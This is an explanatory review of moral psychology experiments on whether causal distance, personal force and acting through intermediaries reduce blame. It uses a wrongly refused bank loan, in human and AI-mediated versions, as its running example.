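# Does causal distance from harm change how people judge AI-mediated actions?

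## What causal distance is and how moral judgment is measured

Causal distance is how far removed a person's act is from a harm it helps cause. Psychologists measure it by the physical means, steps, time or other agents that come between the person and the victim. In many experiments, people judge a harm less severely when the person behind it acted indirectly, for instance by pulling a lever instead of pushing someone, or by getting somebody else to do it. AI systems now act as intermediaries too, recommending or carrying out decisions that can hurt someone when they go wrong. Researchers disagree about whether people then judge the humans involved more leniently or more harshly.

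A bank refuses a loan to an applicant who meets every condition for it. The five versions of this case below differ only in how the refusal comes about. In each, the refusal is wrong and does the applicant the same harm.

1. Officer alone: a loan officer reads the file and refuses.
2. Colleague: the officer tells a colleague to refuse, and the colleague does.
3. Sign-off: an AI system recommends refusal and the officer signs.
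4. Monitoring: an AI system refuses, while the officer watches its decisions and could stop them.
5. Unattended: an AI system refuses and nobody is watching.

In the colleague version, the officer is the instructor and the colleague is the executor. The colleague is also an intermediary, a general term for a person, firm or AI system through which someone else's act brings about an outcome. In the AI versions, an officer who signs is "in the loop", because the refusal needs a person's authorization. An officer who monitors is "on the loop", and in the unattended version every human is "out of the loop".

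The versions differ in what the officer knows as well as in distance. An officer who refuses alone has read the file, while one who signs may have read only the recommendation and may believe that the applicant does not qualify. If people blame the signing officer less, the cause could be the distance or the missing knowledge, and an experiment has to hold one of them constant to find out which.

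### Kinds of distance

Physical contact means that the agent's body touches the victim's. *Pushing moral buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) defines personal force as force that reaches the victim directly from the agent's muscles. Shoving someone with a pole therefore involves personal force without physical contact. Shooting someone does not involve personal force, because an explosion drives the bullet. The loan officer uses neither physical contact nor personal force in any version, so findings about shoving cannot by themselves explain why people might judge the versions differently.

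Spatial proximity is distance in metres. The officer could sit across the desk from the applicant or in another city. Evidence on whether this distance matters is mixed, partly because researchers have asked different questions. *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (Nagel and Waldmann) reports five experiments on the duty to help strangers. Distance made no difference once it was separated from factors that usually accompany it, such as shared group membership and the greater effectiveness of help close by. *The closer you are, the more it hurts* (Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano, 2026) examines whether participants would themselves sacrifice one person to save several. In its second study, participants always acted by pulling a lever, and only the victim's apparent distance changed. Only large differences in distance shifted their choices. That study had only 46 participants,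 according to *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026).

The number of steps means how many events come between the act and the harm. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports three experiments in which 1,302 participants judged more leniently when the chain from act to outcome was longer or its links were weaker. The effect was small once the experimenters controlled for factors that earlier studies had not separated from it. It can also reverse. In *Reversal of fortune*, Freng, Schweitzer and McCrea (2024) reasoned that each extra step after a negligent act gives the person another chance to intervene, so someone who takes none of them looks worse. In three studies with 338 participants, they reversed the effect fairly easily and had trouble producing it in its usual direction. A monitoring officer who lets a series of bad refusals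 through is in much the same position as the defendants in those studies.

Time is the interval between act and harm. In the unattended version, the last human decision may have been to deploy the system, a year before this applicant applied. Longer intervals tend to involve more steps, so time and the number of steps are hard to separate outside an experiment.

An intervening agent makes a choice after the person acts and before the harm occurs. A colleague asked to do something harmful, for example, could refuse. An AI system might count as such an agent or as a complex tool, and how people see it may depend on its perceived autonomy, meaning how free it seems to choose its own goals or means.

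These kinds of distance do not always increase together. In the sign-off version, the AI system comes before the officer, whose signature is the last act before the refusal, just as it is when the officer works alone. In the colleague version, somebody else performs the last act. The monitoring officer performs no act and only fails to prevent one. The five versions therefore run from more human involvement to less, but not in equal steps.

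### The trolley cases

The field's standard materials are two invented cases about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) presented both cases to 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The visitors were self-selected, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are rough, but support was higher for the switch case in every country. The footbridge case differs from the switch case in two ways. The bystander uses personal force, and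 the man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect. In a third case, the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the body of the single worker on it stops the trolley. His death is therefore also the means of saving the five, but no one is pushed, and 72% endorsed the sacrifice.

Results from trolley problems should be applied to the loan case with caution. The bystander weighs one death against five, but wrongly refusing a loan has no comparable benefit. Trolley questions are also usually about what someone should do next, whereas a question about the loan officer would normally be about harm already done.

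### What researchers ask

"Moral judgment" covers several different questions, and a study's result depends on which one the participants answered.

| Measure | A question about the loan case | What the answer concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | Is it permissible for the officer to refuse? | An act, often one still to come |
| Wrongness | How wrong was the officer's behaviour? | An act and the intention behind it |
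| Causal responsibility | How far did the officer bring the refusal about? | The link between act and outcome |
| Blame | How much blame does the officer deserve? | A person, for an act or an outcome |
| Punishment | How much should the bank punish the officer? | A sanction |
| Legal fault | Is the officer or the bank liable? | A legal rule |
| Felt responsibility | (To the officer) How responsible do you consider yourself? | One's own part |

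People can judge an action differently depending on whether they are asked if it is permissible or if it was wrong. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which 65% of the participants who considered the switch case in advance called turning the trolley permissible. When the experimenters told other participants that the bystander had turned it, 49% called the decision morally wrong, compared with the roughly 35% that the first result would suggest.

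In Malle's account, judgments of wrongness apply only to intentional acts, while blame also applies to accidents that people think someone could and should have prevented. Blame is therefore the natural measure for an officer who failed to catch an AI system's mistake. Malle distinguishes punishment from both, as a sanction based on judgments of blame.

Malle lists four meanings of "responsible": having caused something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions, and deserving blame. Someone who rates the signing officer "very responsible" could mean that the signature caused the refusal, or that checking was the officer's job. Ratings from studies that asked only about responsibility therefore do not measure blame.

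Cushman and Greene explain in *The Philosopher in the Theater* that Anglo-American law uses two concepts of causation to assess fault. An act is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it, a test that excludes little. In their example, Frank wins a shooting contest, so Bruce goes without the prize money and cancels a trip home, where his aunt chokes on a cranberry. Bruce would have known how to help, so Frank's winning shot is a factual cause of the harm. In the loan case, the work of the programmer who built the system and the decision of the manager who bought it would also be factual causes. The other concept, proximate causation, covers only causes close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone liable.

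Felt responsibility is the only measure in the table that comes from the person involved. It needs separate evidence because how much observers blame an officer may not match how responsible the officer feels. Asking participants what they would do themselves is also a different measure from asking them to judge someone else's act, and Malle cites several studies in which the two produced different patterns of answers.

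### Why wrongness and blame can come apart

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drink together and then each drive home drunk in the snow. Hal skids into a tree, while Peter skids into a girl and kills her. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Their driving seems equally wrong, yet most people would find it absurd to give them the same sentence.

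Cushman tested the intuition with eight short stories, each in eight versions. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will travel, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go. Separate groups of 160 people answered each question. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

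| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether anyone got hurt hardly affected wrongness, but it mattered a good deal for blame and punishment. (Cushman analysed the average rating of each story. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so these shares would be smaller for single answers.)

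He explains this by proposing that people use two processes. In one, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from the act and consider what the person believed and intended. Judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on the second, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. If he is right, people should judge an officer who knowingly refuses a good applicant about equally wrong whether the officer acts alone or through a colleague, since the belief and intention are the same. Blame could differ more, because the causal link has changed.

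A stranger result supports the account. Cushman's participants read about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival has a fatal allergy to them. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies by coincidence from hazelnuts already in the salad. Participants were more lenient when the rival died. In that version 34.5% gave the runner no prison time, compared with 19.5% in the other, and in a repeat of the study the figures were 45% and 16%. Cushman calls this "blame blocking". The explanation is that some people stop looking for a cause once they find the hazelnuts, and never consider the runner's intention. Critics suggested that participants had misread what the question was about, but Cushman later reported evidence against this. An AI system that plainly produced the harm might similarly draw attention away from a person. The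 comparison is loose, however, because the runner, unlike the officer who signs, did not cause any of the harm.

In two studies that Malle cites, however, ratings of wrongness, blame and permissibility were nearly the same. He suspects that the method explains this, since participants rated acts already performed and used graded scales even for permissibility, which people usually treat as yes-or-no. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review the evidence and still accept the split between measures, but they attribute part of it to perceived carelessness. People who learn of a bad outcome tend to infer that the person was careless, and they blame the person for that. On this reading, Peter gets more blame than Hal partly because the girl's death makes his driving look more reckless. When researchers control for perceived negligence, the outcome still has some effect,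 mostly on punishment.

### How to read a vignette experiment

Cushman's study is a vignette experiment, in which participants read and rate a short invented case whose details the researchers vary. To test the effect of sign-off, a researcher could recruit 200 people, randomly give half of them the officer-alone version and the other half the sign-off version, and ask everyone to rate how much blame the officer deserves from 1 to 7. This is a between-subjects design because each person sees only one version. With random assignment, a reliable difference between the groups' ratings must come from the difference in the text.

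A study needs fewer people if everyone judges both versions, but judging the first case affects how they judge the second. Cushman and Greene report that people who judge a pushing case first are more likely to call a switch case equally bad than people who judge the switch case first. The order affected about 280 people with graduate degrees in philosophy just as much. A between-subjects design avoids this by showing each group only one version, but the two groups may understand "very much blame" differently. Cushman therefore used a scale marked in years of prison for the poppy-seed story.

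Suppose the average blame is 5.6 for the officer alone and 4.9 for the officer who signs, and that the standard deviation, the typical spread of ratings around the average, is 1.4 in both groups. Cohen's d expresses the gap in units of that spread:

d = (5.6 − 4.9) / 1.4 = 0.5

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the two groups' ratings overlap a lot. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the officer-alone version would give more blame than a randomly chosen reader of the sign-off version in about 64 out of 100 pairings. Greene and colleagues found a d of 0.40 for personal force in variants of the footbridge case. A d alone doesn't show whether a result is a fluke, because that also depends on the number of participants. A very large study can establish a tiny effect.

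Participants also bring their own assumptions to a vignette. Greene and colleagues asked participants how likely the plan was to work in real life, and those who expected it to go worse than the story said also found it less acceptable. A reader of the loan case may likewise assume that the AI system is usually right, or that the officer was lazy. Unless the vignette specifies these details, the ratings will partly reflect participants' guesses. Kupfer and colleagues add that most vignettes make the wrongdoer's state of mind easy to read, while the signs in real wrongdoing are often subtle and ambiguous.

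### The views to be tested

Researchers have proposed five views of what distance does to judgment. Some of them can be true together.

- Directness itself matters: people find a harm worse when the agent inflicts it by direct physical force.
- An intermediary lowers blame: people blame someone less for a harm done through another agent than for the same harm done in person.
- Distance matters only as a sign: people go easier on a distant agent because they infer weaker intention, less control or poorer foresight.
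- An AI system relieves people of blame: some of the blame that would have fallen on a human goes to the machine or to no one.
- An AI system concentrates blame on people: observers look past the machine and hold the humans around it to account, including some who had little control over it.

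## The view that direct physical force makes a harm seem worse

The idea that directness itself matters grew out of a broader finding, that people object less to harm that comes about indirectly.

### From indirect harm to physical contact

Royzman and Baron (2002), in *The Preference for Indirect Harm*, asked 54 participants to compare a direct and an indirect way of doing the same harm for the same benefit. In one case, an administrator who runs the database that ranks patients waiting for a liver decides to break the rules and keep the organ from the next patient in line, a former alcoholic. He can lower the patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In another, a zookeeper has to stop a parasite from wiping out 200 rare species and will lose five of them either way. He can poison the animals in which the parasite breeds, or poison the parasite, knowing that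 five species will die out as a result. Across eight such cases, participants tended to judge the direct option worse (d = 0.70).

Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated the liver and zoo cases with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. Both groups leaned the same way as participants in the original study, but less strongly, with effect sizes between 0.24 and 0.55. The effect was weakest among Americans who judged the liver case. Their average and spread imply that about 30% thought it worse to lower the patient's score, 15% thought it worse to raise everyone else's, and 55% saw no difference.

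The administrator types at a keyboard whichever option he picks, so these cases don't involve physical force. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested a related factor, physical contact, in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. On a website, 332 volunteers rated harmful acts on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), with 4 meaning permissible. In one pair of stories, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar to save five people, while Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the bridge for the same purpose. Participants rated Evan's act about one point more permissible than Frank's.

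The researchers wrote six such pairs, and the size of the effect of contact varied widely. It was 0.62 in the boxcar pair and in a pair about a speedboat, 0.30 in a third, and 0.17 or less in the other three, though one of those three effects could be due to chance.

The volunteers then had to explain their ratings. When they had rated contact as worse, 60% of their explanations could account for the difference. In 13%, they denied that contact made any moral difference, and in 32% they attributed their answers to something else, such as a wrong click or a fact that was not in the story. One participant reported being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Cushman and colleagues conclude that people probably react to contact by intuition, work out afterwards what they reacted to, and then sometimes reject it as a reason. This supports the view, because participants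 who were applying a rule they believed in should have been willing to defend it.

The experiment could not show what people were reacting to, because when Frank pushes the man, he touches him, stands next to him, and supplies the force with his own muscles.

### Separating force from contact and proximity

In their first experiment, Greene and colleagues used four versions of the footbridge case to separate the elements of a push. In each, a bystander called Joe can save five workmen by making a man with a heavy backpack fall onto the tracks.

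| What Joe does | Is near the man | Touches him | Uses personal force | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 154 |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 72 |
| Opens a trap door with a switch beside him | Yes | No | No | 160 |
| Opens the trap door with a remote switch | No | No | No | 82 |

Each row differs from the next in only one respect. The hands and pole versions differ in contact, the pole and nearby switch versions in personal force, and the nearby and remote switch versions in proximity. The researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, showed each person one version, and asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, how morally acceptable Joe's action would be.

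Only personal force made a reliable difference. People found it less acceptable to push the man with a pole than to drop him with the nearby switch (d = 0.40). Pushing by hand was not reliably worse than using the pole, and it did not matter whether the switch was close or far away. Greene and colleagues conclude that the earlier effect of contact was really an effect of force. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and with only 72 people in the pole group, the study could have missed a small effect of contact. The result does fit Hornett's (2026) observation, in the philosophical paper *Touching Through*, that in everyday morality people treat touching someone with an object largely as they treat touching them directly.

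Another possible explanation is that participants doubted a shove would work, since the man could resist or miss the track, and trusted the trap door more. They would then be objecting to a plan that seemed likely to kill six people instead of one. After the moral question, the researchers asked participants to estimate how the plan would turn out in real life. The statistical analysis adjusted for these estimates, comparing the versions as if participants' expectations had been the same. It also left out 31 people who said they could not suspend disbelief. The effect of force remained. The researchers point out that adjusting for the estimates is an imperfect control, because someone who dislikes the push may afterwards give it poor odds to justify the dislike.

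In a second experiment, five swimmers are drowning, and a speedboat can reach them in time only if it gets rid of a passenger who cannot swim. Each of 91 people rated one of three versions on the scale from forbidden to obligatory. Pushing the passenger out by hand averaged 2.28 and pushing him with an oar 2.33, again about equal, while accelerating so that he tumbles off the back averaged 3.3. The effect of force was 0.69, larger than on the footbridge, but this figure is imprecise because only about 30 people rated each version. All three averages fall below 4, the point marked "permissible", so removing the force made the killing seem less bad but still not acceptable.

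### Force matters when the harm is intended

In all of these versions, the agent needs the victim to fall. Greene and colleagues next tested whether force also makes people judge an agent more harshly when the harm is only a side effect. They gave each of 366 people one of four new cases.

Two of the cases involve no personal force. In the loop case, the body of the man on the side track stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy weight behind the man stops it, so his death is a side effect. The remaining two cases involve personal force. In both, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in the way. In one version, Joe collides with the man while running and knocks him to his death as a side effect. In the other, Joe has to push him aside.

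People rated the deliberate push less acceptable than each of the other three cases, which did not differ reliably from one another. They rated running into the man and knocking him off the bridge no worse than diverting a trolley by remote switch, although the collision involved both contact and muscular force. The effect of combining force and intention was reliable but small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings that the analysis did not attribute to other factors.

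The researchers checked the result by regrouping the 19 stories about harmful actions from the 2006 study of contact. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory).

| | Harm is the means | Harm is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| No personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Force lowered ratings by about two-thirds of a point when the harm was the means, but made no reliable difference when the harm was a side effect. But the top left cell contains only three stories, and intention mattered in this set even without force, though it had not in the four new cases. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that force matters only when the harm is intended than the claim that intention matters only when force is used.

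"Intention" is also ambiguous here. Joe needs to push the man out of his way, but he does not need him to die. Greene and colleagues admit that someone could say the same of the original footbridge case, where Joe needs only the man's body in front of the trolley. Their experiments most clearly compare a shove that is part of Joe's plan with a collision that is not.

### Why force might have this effect

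One explanation is emotional. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) had people rate 46 dilemmas for emotional arousal, and the ratings depended on personal force, intention and who stood to benefit. Greene and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. To plan a movement, the brain has to represent both the goal and the muscular force needed to achieve it. A part of moral judgment may monitor such plans and reject any that would reach a harmful goal by direct force. This would explain why force and intention have to occur together, but Greene and colleagues present it as an idea for further research and did not test it in their experiments.

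A lower rating could also come about in two ways. Force might make people more averse to the harmful act, or it might make them give less weight to the lives it saves. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, separated the two with a method called process dissociation. Participants see some dilemmas in which causing harm prevents a greater harm, and matching ones in which it does not. The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U and otherwise rejects harm with probability D. Someone deciding by outcomes rejects harm only in the dilemmas where it does no good overall. The two probabilities then follow from how often the person rejects harm in each kind:

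U = (share rejected when harm does no good overall) − (share rejected when it prevents greater harm)

D = (share rejected when it prevents greater harm) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects harm in 90% of the first kind of dilemma and 60% of the second has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Ludwig and colleagues found that D was higher and U lower in personal dilemmas than in impersonal ones, meaning that people were more averse to the act and less guided by its benefits. They asked participants whether they would act themselves, so the finding may not apply exactly to judgments of others. If it does, only the stronger aversion could apply to a wrongly refused loan, because the refusal has no greater benefit that people could overlook.

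### The replication in 45 countries

The original experiments used small American samples. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated them through 140 laboratories in 45 countries, and 27,502 people completed the survey. The researchers sorted the countries into three cultural clusters and tested each cluster separately. Each participant judged one trolley case and then a speedboat case of the same type.

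They measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it does not. They decided in advance to treat anything above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, anything below 1/10 as strong evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. The table shows the results after all exclusions. Its last column is for the interaction, which is the extra effect of force when the harm is intended.

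| Cluster | Effect of force, trolley (d) | Effect of force, speedboat (d) | Bayes factor for the interaction, trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.37 | 9.4 |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.27 | over 100 billion |

The effect of force passed the threshold in every cluster and in both stories. Bago and colleagues also found no evidence that physical contact matters, consistent with the original study. In the trolley cases, however, whether the death was a means or a side effect had a larger effect than force in the Southern (0.64) and Western (0.70) clusters.

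The main analyses left out 81% of the people who finished the survey, mostly because more than half of them already knew dilemmas of this kind. Others failed attention checks, found the material confusing or were not native speakers of the survey's language. This left 1,569 people for the test of force on the footbridge. The effect of force does not depend on these exclusions. When the researchers put back the people who knew such dilemmas, the effect was between 0.30 and 0.44 in every cluster and story, and the evidence was still strong when they excluded nobody.

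The evidence for the interaction is weaker. It was strong for both stories in the Western cluster but inconclusive for both in the Eastern and Southern clusters, although the Southern trolley result fell just short. There may have been too few participants. The team had planned for 1,800 people per cluster but ended up with 323 in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern. The Southern trolley result became strong when the analysis included people who already knew such dilemmas, and the Eastern one did too when nobody was excluded. The speedboat results in those two clusters remained inconclusive in every analysis. The researchers suspect that some participants there struggled with the story, which was originally written for Americans.

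The replication therefore supports the first part of the original finding more strongly than the second. People in all three clusters objected more to force when the agent needed the victim to fall. It remains unclear whether people outside the Western cluster also overlook force when the harm is a side effect. "Universal" is too strong a word even for the first part, because the participants were mostly young and educated, all had internet access, and none came from small-scale societies.

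### How far the view reaches

These experiments are good evidence that physical force in its own right makes a harm seem worse. The effect appeared on several continents and with different victims, tools and rating scales, and it remained when researchers controlled for what participants expected to happen. It occurs even though many people, including Greene and colleagues, doubt that muscular force ought to matter morally.

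Personal force also stops playing a role very early on the scale of causal distance. Once Joe uses a trap door, gravity moves the victim and Joe applies no personal force. Moving the switch further away then makes no difference. A gunshot doesn't involve personal force either, and neither does anything in the loan case, from a signature to a typed prompt, so personal force cannot explain any difference between the loan case's five versions.

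Ludwig and colleagues define a personal case more loosely, as one in which the agent carries out the harmful act at first hand. In their example, a doctor personally withholds a drug from one patient to treat five others. In the impersonal version, a doctor types a command that makes a computer-controlled drip redirect the drug. By this definition, an officer who refuses alone acts personally, and one who leaves the refusal to an AI system does not. But the distinction doesn't support the view about physical force, because neither doctor pushes or strikes the patient. The two doctors differ in whether a machine completes the act, and evidence about poles and trap doors cannot show how much that matters.

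Force seems to matter mainly when the agent intends the harm. An officer who approves a bad recommendation usually believes that the applicant doesn't qualify, and one who misses an AI system's mistake doesn't want it to happen. The experiments also asked whether an act would be acceptable or permissible, not how much blame someone deserved afterwards, so the d of 0.40 doesn't measure how much blame falls when a person uses a machine.

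This view may help explain why every version of the loan case feels milder than an assault. An assault combines force with the intention to hurt, the combination participants rated worst. But unlike a refused loan, an assault also injures someone's body, so force is at most part of the reason.

Using AI for physical work could change whether a person uses personal force. A security guard who shoves a trespasser uses it, while a guard who orders a robot to do the shoving does not, because the robot's motors supply the force. If the view is right, people should find the second guard's conduct less bad. But the robot would also be an intermediary, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of using an intermediary from the effect of removing muscular force, just as the pole experiment separated force from touch.

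Physical force cannot explain why some people preferred the indirect option in the liver case, because the administrator only typed in numbers either way. Ziano and colleagues asked participants how the two options differed. Those who thought the direct one was worse tended to see it as more intentional, more active or more obviously harmful, and to give that as their reason. These are correlations, and people may have come up with the reasons after making up their minds. The administrator also did everything himself, so the case doesn't show how people judge a harm that someone else carries out.

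## The view that acting through another person lowers blame

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. Merck kept making the drugs. It did not set the new price, but it probably expected the increase and shared in the profit.

Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) begin *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* with this case because its indirectness has nothing to do with physical force. If Merck had raised the price itself, the chain of events between the company and the patients might have been no shorter. The difference is that another firm took the step that hurt the patients, which, according to the view examined here, is enough to make people more lenient towards Merck.

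### The drug company experiments

In experiment 1A, 150 people recruited online read about company X, which makes a cancer drug for $2.50 a pill and sells it for $3. One group read that X raised the price to $9, which made the drug worth $10 million more to the company. Another group read that X sold the rights for $12 million to a smaller company, Y, which raised the price to $15 to recover its costs. Both groups rated how unethical X's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The ratings averaged 6.85 when X raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, even though patients paid more after the sale. This is an effect size (d) of about 0.7.

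A third group saw both cases and, on average, judged that X had behaved worse by selling the rights than by raising the price. Their ratings averaged 0.94 on a scale from −5 (raising the price is much worse) to 5 (selling the rights is much worse).

Judging one case on its own is called separate evaluation, and judging several together is called joint evaluation. People who see a single case rely on features they can assess without a comparison. Paharia and colleagues cite earlier research on second-hand music dictionaries. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for a like-new one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. When people saw both, they offered more for the larger one. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Similarly, a price of $15 a pill may be hard to judge until people see it next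 to a price of $9. Researchers therefore tend to treat separate evaluation as closer to intuition and joint evaluation as closer to reflection.

Experiments 1B and 1C produced the same reversal. In 1B, a developer either cleans up 40% of the toxic waste on a site and builds homes there, or sells the site to another developer who builds without cleaning up anything. In 1C, an electricity company either cuts the pollution controls at a coal plant, which raises emissions by 25%, or sells the plant to a firm that cuts the controls further, which raises emissions by 75%.

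| Story | X acts itself (1 to 10) | X sells to another firm (1 to 10) | Side by side (above 0 = selling is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug price | 6.85 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| Toxic land | 7.09 | 5.80 | 1.17 |
| Coal plant | 6.92 | 5.21 | 2.81 |

The reversal does not prove that people stop caring about indirectness once they compare cases. The sale led to more harm in all three stories, so people may still have preferred indirectness but given more weight to the difference in harm. To rule this out, the researchers had to make the harm equal.

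### What company X knew and controlled

In Experiments 2A and 2B, the price always rose to $9 and X always gained $10 million. The researchers also tested whether people were lenient only because they assumed that X had not foreseen the price rise or could not control it. In one added version, X knew before the sale what Y would charge. In another, X kept the drug and paid Y $100,000 to sell it for $9 under Y's name.

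In 2A, 518 residents of Kentucky each rated one version. In 2B, 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four.

| Version | Average when rated alone (2A) | Average when rated with the others (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| X raises the price | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| X sells the rights and Y raises the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| The same, and X knew that Y would do so | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| X pays Y to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

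People who read only one version rated X as less unethical in all three indirect versions than in the direct one. The gap was 1.60 points for the plain sale (d = 0.50). It was about half that, 0.83 points (d = 0.26), when Y was a hired front and X knew about the price rise and had arranged it.

The 43 people who rated all four versions were lenient only about the plain sale. They rated the other two indirect versions within 0.16 of a point of the direct one. The sample is small for showing that there is no difference, but the test is more sensitive because each person compared all the versions. Paharia and colleagues conclude that, on reflection, people treat indirectness as a reason for leniency only when it suggests that someone knew or controlled less, but that they intuitively give some leniency just because there is an intermediary.

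The result for the hired front fits poorly with Cushman's account, in which judgments of wrongness depend almost entirely on what a person believed and intended. "How unethical was X's behaviour?" is closer to a question about wrongness than one about blame, and X's knowledge and purpose seem the same whether it charges $9 itself or pays Y to do so. Yet people who read only the second version judged X more leniently. Either an intermediary affects judgments of wrongness too, or some readers did not fully understand that the price was X's idea. They read that Y "agreed to sell" at $9 and could have held Y partly responsible for the price.

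Experiment 3 tested whether people are lenient because they do not stop to ask why a company would act through someone else. About 140 people took part. Those who read about a sale learned that X knew what Y would charge. Some of them also read, before rating X, that it might have sold the drug to avoid bad press. They judged X more harshly (5.42 on average) than those who read about this motive only after rating X (4.40). Both groups thought the motive had influenced X to a similar degree, so the difference seems to come from having the motive in mind when rating X. X scored 6.36 when it raised the price itself. However, nobody who read this direct version considered a bad motive, such as greed, before rating X. Mentioning one might make any act look worse, so the experiment cannot show that the effect is specific to indirect acts.

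In Experiment 4, 743 people rated their own willingness to hire a cleaner directly for $7 an hour or to hire a firm for $6.50 an hour, both below the $8 minimum wage. People who saw only one option were slightly more willing to use the firm (3.61 against 3.05 out of 10), though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). People who saw both options preferred to hire the cleaner directly (3.92 against 3.44).

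Paharia and colleagues call the leniency a bias. Joint and separate evaluation of the cases in experiment 1 led to contradictory judgments, so at least one of the two methods must be misleading. They accept that joint evaluation can mislead, because it draws attention to whatever is easiest to compare. But they still fault separate evaluation, because the best excuses for acting indirectly, lack of knowledge and lack of control, don't fully explain the leniency. They suggest that the bias may also make juries too lenient, though they did not test this. United States law treats someone who hires a killer as a murderer, but jurors hear that case without a direct killing to compare it with.

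### A hired attacker

Paharia and colleagues asked only about company X, so their results do not show how people judged company Y. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado asked about both parties in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (2024). In their story, loosely based on a real case, Adam contacts Ben online, meets him, and gives him instructions for attacking a woman, Veronica, and making it look like an accident. Ben attacks her and she dies. Both men admit what they did. Ben says he would not have done it without Adam's instructions, and Adam says Ben's actions were the main cause of her death.

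In the first study, 90 British participants rated both men from 0 to 100. For punishment, 100 meant life imprisonment.

| Measure | Adam (instructor) | Ben (executor) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | 75.0 | 89.9 | 0.56 |
| Blame | 83.4 | 91.0 | 0.40 |
| Punishment | 79.9 | 87.7 | 0.42 |

(Each d here compares two ratings by the same people, so it is not directly comparable with the values for separate groups above.)

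Ben scored higher on every measure, but participants blamed both men heavily. The two blame ratings add up to 174, so participants did not treat blame as a fixed amount to be split between the men. Paharia and colleagues had suggested that thinking of blame this way might help to produce leniency towards people who act indirectly. Participants also answered in a second format, which forced them to divide 100 points between the two men. Averaged over both formats, Ben received 58% of the causal responsibility and 54% of the blame.

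The second study added a later cause. Half of the 99 participants read that Veronica survived with a permanently damaged leg, which later made her fall down the stairs and die. They judged both men less causally responsible and less deserving of punishment than the other half did. They also blamed the men slightly less, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Participants thought this death was harder for both men to foresee, which may partly explain the lower ratings. Even with the fall, average ratings of causal responsibility stayed above 75 for both men.

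In this second sample, participants did not reliably differ in how much they blamed or punished the instructor and the executor, even when the attack itself killed Veronica. The differences returned when the researchers combined the 140 people from both studies who had read that version, so the gap is small enough for a study of this size to miss.

The third study, with 136 participants, varied what each man intended. Adam told Ben either to kill or to "rough up" Veronica. Ben then killed her either intentionally or by accident.

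| Measure | Adam wanted her hurt | Adam wanted her dead |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Adam 80.3, Ben 95.4 | Adam 88.9, Ben 91.8 |
| Blame | Adam 85.2, Ben 94.0 | Adam 91.9, Ben 92.3 |
| Punishment | Adam 81.8, Ben 94.4 | Adam 90.3, Ben 89.5 |

Participants judged Adam less harshly than Ben only when Adam had not wanted Veronica to die. When Adam had ordered the killing, they judged the two men about equally. Ben's intention made no reliable difference, which is surprising because belief and desire strongly affected blame in Cushman's stories. The ratings may have been too close to 100 to rise further. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to use less severe outcomes.

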